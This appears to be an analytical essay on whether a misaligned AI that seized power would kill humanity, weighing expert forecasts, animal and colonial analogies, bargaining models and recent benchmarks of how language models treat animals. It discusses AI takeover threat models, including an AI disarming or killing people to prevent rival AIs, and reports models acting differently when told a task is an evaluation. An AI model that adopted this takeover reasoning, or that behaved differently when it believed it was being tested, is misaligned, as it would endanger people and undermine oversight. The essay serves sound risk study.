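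The critic expects 89% of people to die if an AI takes over, while Greenblatt expects 50%. The two figures seem to cover different cases. The critic's overall forecast, which does not assume a takeover, gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant is kept, as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. If half of the people die in the middle group, average deaths across the first two groups are 89%. The critic therefore appears to count almost no takeovers in which large numbers of people survive, and such takeovers lower Greenblatt's average.

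The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate carefully. When current models defy their users, the critic says, they often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious character. An AI like that might kill people even if it greatly harmed itself by doing so, and arguments about how little it would lose by sparing them would not apply.

Greenblatt's figure for deaths during the takeover is based partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. Some readers object that coup leaders need subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, while an AI with enough robots would need neither. But until it had those robots, it would depend on people to run power stations and factories, and killing them early could ruin its plans.

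### Trade, avoidance and indifference

Some writers expect people to survive because they would be useful. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) estimates what ants could earn if people could talk to them. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. An AI could talk to people, so it would not face the barrier that prevents people from trading with ants. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might take the AI fewer resources than a fight.

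Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything people can at some point. Economists' standard reply to this worry is Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia spends eight hours making 30 hot dog buns and trades them to Sylvania for 15 hot dogs, which Freedonia would have needed nine hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the hot dogs but would have needed 20 to make the buns. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia makes each product faster.

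Yudkowsky objects that the law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries exist. It shows that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by ignoring it, but not that trading is better than taking Sylvania's land. Owners likewise stopped keeping working horses once the horses' labour was worth less than their feed. If an AI could produce more with Earth's sunlight than people would give it in trade, it would gain by taking the sunlight. Grace's argument is therefore most convincing for the early years of powerful AI, while people can still do some things more cheaply than machines.

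Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI, also expects an AI with different goals to prefer a settlement to a war. One critic replied that a settlement could be better for both sides than fighting and still leave people much worse off than they are now.

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Brennan-Marquez argues that cooperation, avoidance and indifference are far more common in nature than extermination. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch more rodents there. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and people ignore most plankton. More power makes it easier to exterminate a rival, but it also makes it easier to avoid one or work with it. He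 therefore sees no reason to expect AIs and humans to break the pattern.

The conclusion depends on counting every pair of species equally. Most of those pairs hardly compete for anything, whereas an AI that wanted Earth's land and energy would compete with people for both. Brennan-Marquez admits that human indifference has destroyed many rainforest species, and that human welfare could become collateral damage in the same way. Greater power also need not make every option easier by the same amount. Once an AI can easily clear a planet, avoiding its inhabitants may be the hardest option left.

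Freitas Groff (2023) also reasoned from past cases, collecting types of event that an AI takeover might resemble. The resulting estimates were high for the expected degree of AI control over the world but much lower for the chance of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and dependent on subjective judgement, but it gives some support to the view that humans losing power and humans dying out are separate risks.

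### Where they differ on fact and where on survival

The sides disagree on several matters of fact, including whether ordinary training tends to produce an AI that cares about people in a way they would welcome, and whether one AI would win quickly or several would fight. They also disagree about whether killing people would make a takeover easier, and whether anyone else, such as aliens, would offer the AI something in return for sparing humans. Researchers can learn something about training and about how AIs compete by studying real systems before a takeover, but they have no comparable way to study aliens.

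Other disagreements are about how to define death. If an AI destroyed everyone's body but kept scans of their brains and later ran the scans as digital people, Soares would call that death, because most people he meets would. Greenblatt would call it death only if the people concerned would still object after thinking it over. He adds that the definition makes little difference to his estimate, because an AI that cared enough to run digital copies could keep the original bodies alive with few extra resources. Soares also says that an AI that replaced people with improved imitations would have killed them. Both men would count people as alive if they remained on Earth with limited technology and no say over anything else, but Soares thinks this outcome is unlikely.

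The dispute over altered humans is mostly about fact rather than definitions. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI rewires them, without informed consent, into somebody very different. He includes such cases in the second row of his table, where the chance of extinction is only 4%, because he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would be unlikely to settle on anything so specific about the people now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that cared slightly about people would usually alter them. If they are right, much of the 85% that Greenblatt counts as protection would lead to outcomes that he would call death.

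Greenblatt doesn't think these numbers should change what anyone does, because even a takeover that killed nobody would leave people without power and make the future much worse. Soares likewise cares more about losing that future than about whether a few people survive in something like a zoo. Shulman objects that most people care mainly about whether they and their families will be killed, so researchers who predict near-certain death need good evidence for it. He says climate campaigners, similarly, should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

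## Where the comparison with animals holds and where it fails

Both sides of the dispute over AI takeover cite how people treat animals. Soares points to the horses that people stopped breeding, and Christiano to the small but real care that people take of weaker creatures. Each example applies to AI only if an AI would resemble people in whatever caused the outcome. The table lists the resemblance required for each of the four factors behind decisions about animals, and for losses that nobody decided on.

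| Factor | What people have done | It carries over to an AI if |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Killed animals they believed were costly or dangerous, often on poor figures | People can obstruct or endanger it, and killing them is the easiest way to prevent that |
| Cost | Stopped short of eradication because the last animals were expensive to find | It is much better at killing people than at finding survivors |
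| Values | Spared animals they liked, especially when somebody else bore the danger | It likes people, and they no longer get in its way |
| Law | Held one another to promises about animals | There are several AIs, and those that want to protect people can make the others comply |
| Unintended loss | Cleared habitat and overhunted without deciding to end a species | Its industry damages what people need to live, and no AI takes charge of preventing it |

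The first half of the condition on harm probably holds early on, because people could switch an AI off or seize its hardware. It would have more to fear from them than ranchers had from wolves. But an AI may not repeat the errors people made in judging harm from animals. Ranchers guessed at their losses, and nobody could get Mao to consider the insects that sparrows ate. A capable AI might measure the danger from people well and stop treating them as a threat once they no longer were one. However, an AI whose computing budget depended on guarding people would have the same reason to exaggerate the danger as the hunters' agency that relied on stockmen for funding.

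The high cost of finding the last goats on Raoul kept them alive for decades, but the difficulty of finding people would protect them less. An AI that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive, scattered over every continent and good at hiding. But human populations seldom grow by more than 4% a year, so killing 5% of the survivors each year would be enough to shrink the population. Survivors would also need farms and fuel, which are easy to see from the air. The difficulty of finding them would matter most to an AI that didn't need to kill everyone and could settle for keeping their numbers down.

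People have become fonder of predators as they have grown richer and moved away from them. An AI that liked people a little might change in the same way, and be most dangerous while it had few resources and was insecure. If it did not like people at all to begin with, security would not make it fond of them, just as city dwellers still dislike cockroaches despite having little to fear from them.

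Law depends on having more than one powerful party. A student could stop the Tellico Dam in court because the federal agency building it obeyed judges, but no court could enforce a ruling against a single AI that had all the power. Several AIs could hold one another to a promise about how to treat people, but they could also withdraw it, as Congress withdrew legal protection from wolves.

India's farmers killed their vultures with a painkiller that nobody knew was toxic to the birds. Losses from ignorance like this are a poor guide to AI, because people would protest if an AI were killing them, and it is very unlikely to overlook that. The bison hunt is a better guide. Hunters could see the herds shrinking, but because anyone could hunt, a hunter who stopped would only have left more bison for the others. AIs competing for energy could be in the same position, even if each of them would prefer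 people to live.

### Threats, bargains and dependence

No animal can build something that would overpower humans, but people could build a rival AI, and Soares considers this a reason for an AI to kill them. The threat of a rival gives an AI a reason to act against people that humans don't have to act against animals. But it is a stronger reason to disarm people than to kill them, because taking away their data centres and chip factories would remove most of the threat.

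People can also negotiate, which counts in their favour. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard model in which war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by settling. To take an invented example, suppose the resources at stake are worth 100, the AI has an 80% chance of winning them all, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, the AI would end up with 70 from a war and people with 10, so any split that gives the AI between 70 and 90 is better for both.

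Goldstein expects such settlements to fail often. The two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Their relative power would also keep changing. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100. If the AI expects to have a 99% chance of winning next year, and to lose 1 by fighting, it will then accept nothing below 98. People who foresee this may prefer to fight now, when they can expect to get 10, rather than end up with 2. Human armies also limit wars by respecting borders and sparing each other's civilians, but an AI may have no territory or civilians that people could spare in return.

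Goldstein limits the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power and says it doesn't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills, because fighting harms the stronger side less and less as the gap in power widens. Bargaining therefore helps people more before a takeover than after one. Pleading could work for longer, since it only requires the AI to care a little about people. People could also write their own petitions, whereas the hippo Selmo needed humans to write his.

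Dependence may protect people from an AI less than it protects wild species from people. The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* reports that at least half of the world economy relies moderately or heavily on nature, and some of what people do for wild species is self-interest. Mao ended the campaign against sparrows when insects ate the crops. An AI might need people only until it had machines to replace them, as farmers needed horses only until they had tractors.

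The origin of an AI's values could lead it to treat people better or worse than people treat animals. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether training on human writing can reproduce the sympathy that evolved in humans. Most of that writing is about people and what they want, so it could give an AI more regard for people than people have for wolves. If Anyone Builds It suggests that humans pick up new concerns from their surroundings because of peer pressure and a tribal past, which AIs lack. It also doubts that a concern acquired in training would survive once an AI began to examine and modify itself. Whether it would survive can't be tested on existing systems, because none has been free to rebuild its own values.

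Having several AIs could also help or hurt people. The AIs might race for resources, but rivals can watch one another. The whaling nations agreed to stop whaling when most of them had little left to lose by stopping. AIs might similarly agree to leave Earth alone once they had richer sources of energy elsewhere, though this would help only if people had survived until then.

### Which animals, and how to count them

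The harm people have done to animals looks fairly small if one counts extinct species. Biologists have recorded about 1% of known vertebrate species as going extinct over five centuries. The harm looks much greater if one considers weight or land use, since the total weight of wild land mammals has fallen by more than half since 1850 and farms now cover more than a third of land. According to the conservation group WWF, the vertebrate populations that biologists monitor have shrunk by an average of 73% since 1970, though many have grown. UNEP misdescribes this figure as the share of wildlife populations that have vanished.

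The 1% might be the relevant figure for whether humanity would survive, and one of the larger figures for how many people would die. But each figure is an average over animals that people hunted, farmed, protected or never noticed. Humans would not be a random draw from that mixture, so none of the figures is a probability for humans.

The choice of animal matters just as much. Apes are rare and live where people let them. Cattle are numerous, but their owners decide when they breed and die. Most plankton live much as they would if there were no people. It is more useful to choose an animal by what it has that people want, what harm it can do and whether anything can replace it than by resemblance. Writers usually go by resemblance, picking apes because they are close relatives of humans or ants because the gap in intelligence is so wide. By the more useful criteria, humans would at first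 be most like wolves on a cattle range, because they would occupy land and be able to hurt the AI. People whose work the AI still needed would be more like horses in 1900. Humans would be like plankton only if the AI wanted almost nothing on Earth.

Even a careful selection of cases will be skewed, because agencies and courts keep files on animals that somebody loved or feared. Anyone relying on the best-documented cases will therefore overestimate how often people make a decision about an animal at all.

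### Conquered peoples, and humans who serve ants

Conquered peoples are the main alternative to animals as a comparison for humans living with powerful AI. Goldstein suggests that humans and AIs might live like two ethnic groups in one country, where the danger is civil war. This comparison fits better than wildlife in that both sides can speak and make agreements. In 1840 Māori chiefs in New Zealand signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, which promised to protect Māori lands. Settlers and governments took most of the land anyway, and by 1896 the Māori population had fallen to about 42,000. It is now close to 900,000. The treaty did little to protect Māori land while settlers wanted it, but later generations have been able to seek its enforcement through a tribunal, which has heard claims since 1975 that the Crown broke the treaty.

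The comparison with colonized peoples is weaker on ability and kinship. Māori could learn whatever the colonists knew, the two peoples intermarried, and many New Zealanders today descend from both. Humans might never catch up with a superintelligent AI, and it might never come to see them as its own kind. These differences make the survival of most conquered peoples weaker evidence that humans would survive such an AI.

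In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer reverses the usual comparison and imagines humans who try to do what ants want. Seven invented memoirs make up most of the chapter. In one, humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm them and release them beside ant colonies to spear them. In another, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they cannot use an antifungal drug and must let a fungus destroy the colonies. In the last, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, but has no way to ask them.

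Ants could never have set goals for humans, as Conitzer admits, but the memoirs describe what success would look like, not how to achieve it. They show why speech gives people only a limited advantage over animals. People can tell an AI that they want to live, but they cannot give useful instructions about options they do not understand. Wildlife managers are already in the council's position when they decide whether an elephant is better off moved or shot. How far the problem would extend to people depends on how far AI surpasses them. Conitzer considers whether people could still follow its reasoning with enough effort and help, but sees no good reason to be confident that they could.

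### What conservation spending suggests

In 2023, people spent about $220 billion on what UNEP calls nature-based solutions, which means protecting, restoring or managing nature in ways that also benefit people. That was about 0.2% of world output, based on UNEP's figure that $571 billion is 0.5%. Christiano guesses that sparing humanity would use at most a billionth of an AI's resources. People already spend about two million times that share on nature, which seems reassuring.

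The $220 billion spent on nature is weak evidence, partly because so much of it serves people. It includes $66 billion for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing and $15 billion for treating wastewater. Public spending on biodiversity and landscapes alone was $82 billion, or about 0.07% of output. That is still far more than a billionth, but UN News (2026) compares the full $220 billion with the $7.3 trillion that went into activities that damage nature. Most of the $7.3 trillion is private investment and lending, so the two sums are not strictly comparable. Even so, a civilisation can spend far more than a billionth of its output on nature and still destroy a great deal of it.

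An average share is also a poor guide to what any one species receives. Most threatened species received none of the conservation money that Guénard and colleagues traced. An AI that spent 0.2% of its resources on things it mildly valued might spend none of that 0.2% on humans.

Christiano's fraction is measured against everything an AI could eventually gather in space, but sparing people would take a much larger share of the resources of an AI still confined to Earth. Eight billion people living as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, would fill about 4% of the world's land, and their farms take up far more than that. Better ways of growing food could reduce the farmland needed, but not immediately. A patient AI could treat giving up this land as a brief loss, while one with a high discount rate would consider it a large sacrifice. An AI willing to give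 up only 0.2% of its resources would not leave people that much land.

### How current AI models weigh harm to animals

Researchers have begun to test how AI language models treat creatures weaker than people. In AnimalHarmBench (2025), a model answers questions about animals, some taken from Reddit, and another model judges the answers. ANIMA, a later test, grades a model's moral reasoning on 13 points. According to *Assert, don't describe* (2026), ANIMA was once called the Animal Harm Benchmark, and its subjects include wild animals and wildlife management.

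Models tend to share the views of the people whose writing they learned from. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models about 1,000 remarks, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classed 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. In a second experiment, seven models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, and they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. American adults also favoured humans, but less strongly.

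The models may favour humans because humans are more intelligent. When the questions described a human and a chimpanzee as equally capable, the models favoured neither. Five of the seven would save a more capable chimpanzee before a less capable human. A superintelligent AI that applied the same principle would rank people below itself. This reading is tentative because the questions drew attention to mental ability, which may have led the models to give it more weight.

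Models' actions can also be worse than their words. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. The closest match to each request always involved exploiting animals. Booking at random would have avoided such outings 65% of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7% of the time and the worst 19%. Chance is a harsh standard, since a good agent books what the customer asks for. Nobody has given human travel agents the same requests for comparison. The models' choices also reflected the public's uneven concern for animals. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii in 83% of cases and a marine park in Orlando in 1%. Across the 13 scenarios, they tended to do better where more of the public discussion was about animal welfare.

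*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the powerful will spare the weak when doing so takes little. In this farming game, nine models drove tractors through a pasture. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without damage or extra fuel, or swerve, which usually used about 1% of its fuel. All the models steered around rocks, which damage the tractor, so they were able to swerve when they had a reason to. The briefing included a line saying that the drivers' morality would count towards their score, but didn't define morality. With that line, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met, and the older GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Without it, all eight models that gave comparable results drove over at least 84%.

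Some models killed more animals when swerving used more fuel. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ran down 17% of animals when swerving used one unit of fuel and 39% when it used eight. But some models killed animals even when swerving used no fuel. In the dispute over takeover, this supports one side's claim that a small motive can be enough when sparing others takes little, and the other side's claim that without a motive, others aren't safe even when sparing them takes nothing. All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, perhaps because farmed animals are somebody's property. The line about morality did not stop the models from taking a neighbour's corn. The game prompted them about each animal as the tractor reached it but never on the way to the neighbour's field, so they may have taken a harm into account mainly when prompted about it.

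Training can increase a model's concern for others, but the effect may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked good AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on the ANIMA benchmark, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message, though the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The compassion extended to humans, whom the documents had not covered. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated samples.

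These tests are weak evidence of how a far more powerful system would treat people. Developers train models to put humans first, so a model that runs over a simulated boar may still care about a person. Several models called the farm a game, in which nobody really dies. Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 19% to 10% when the briefing said that the shift was an evaluation, and to below 1% when it said that animals counted towards the score. If Anyone Builds It argues that good behaviour in training is little evidence of how an AI with vastly more options would behave, and the same must be true of bad behaviour. The most relevant result is probably that the models' conduct depended so much on a single line of instructions, because people would no longer be writing the instructions after a takeover.
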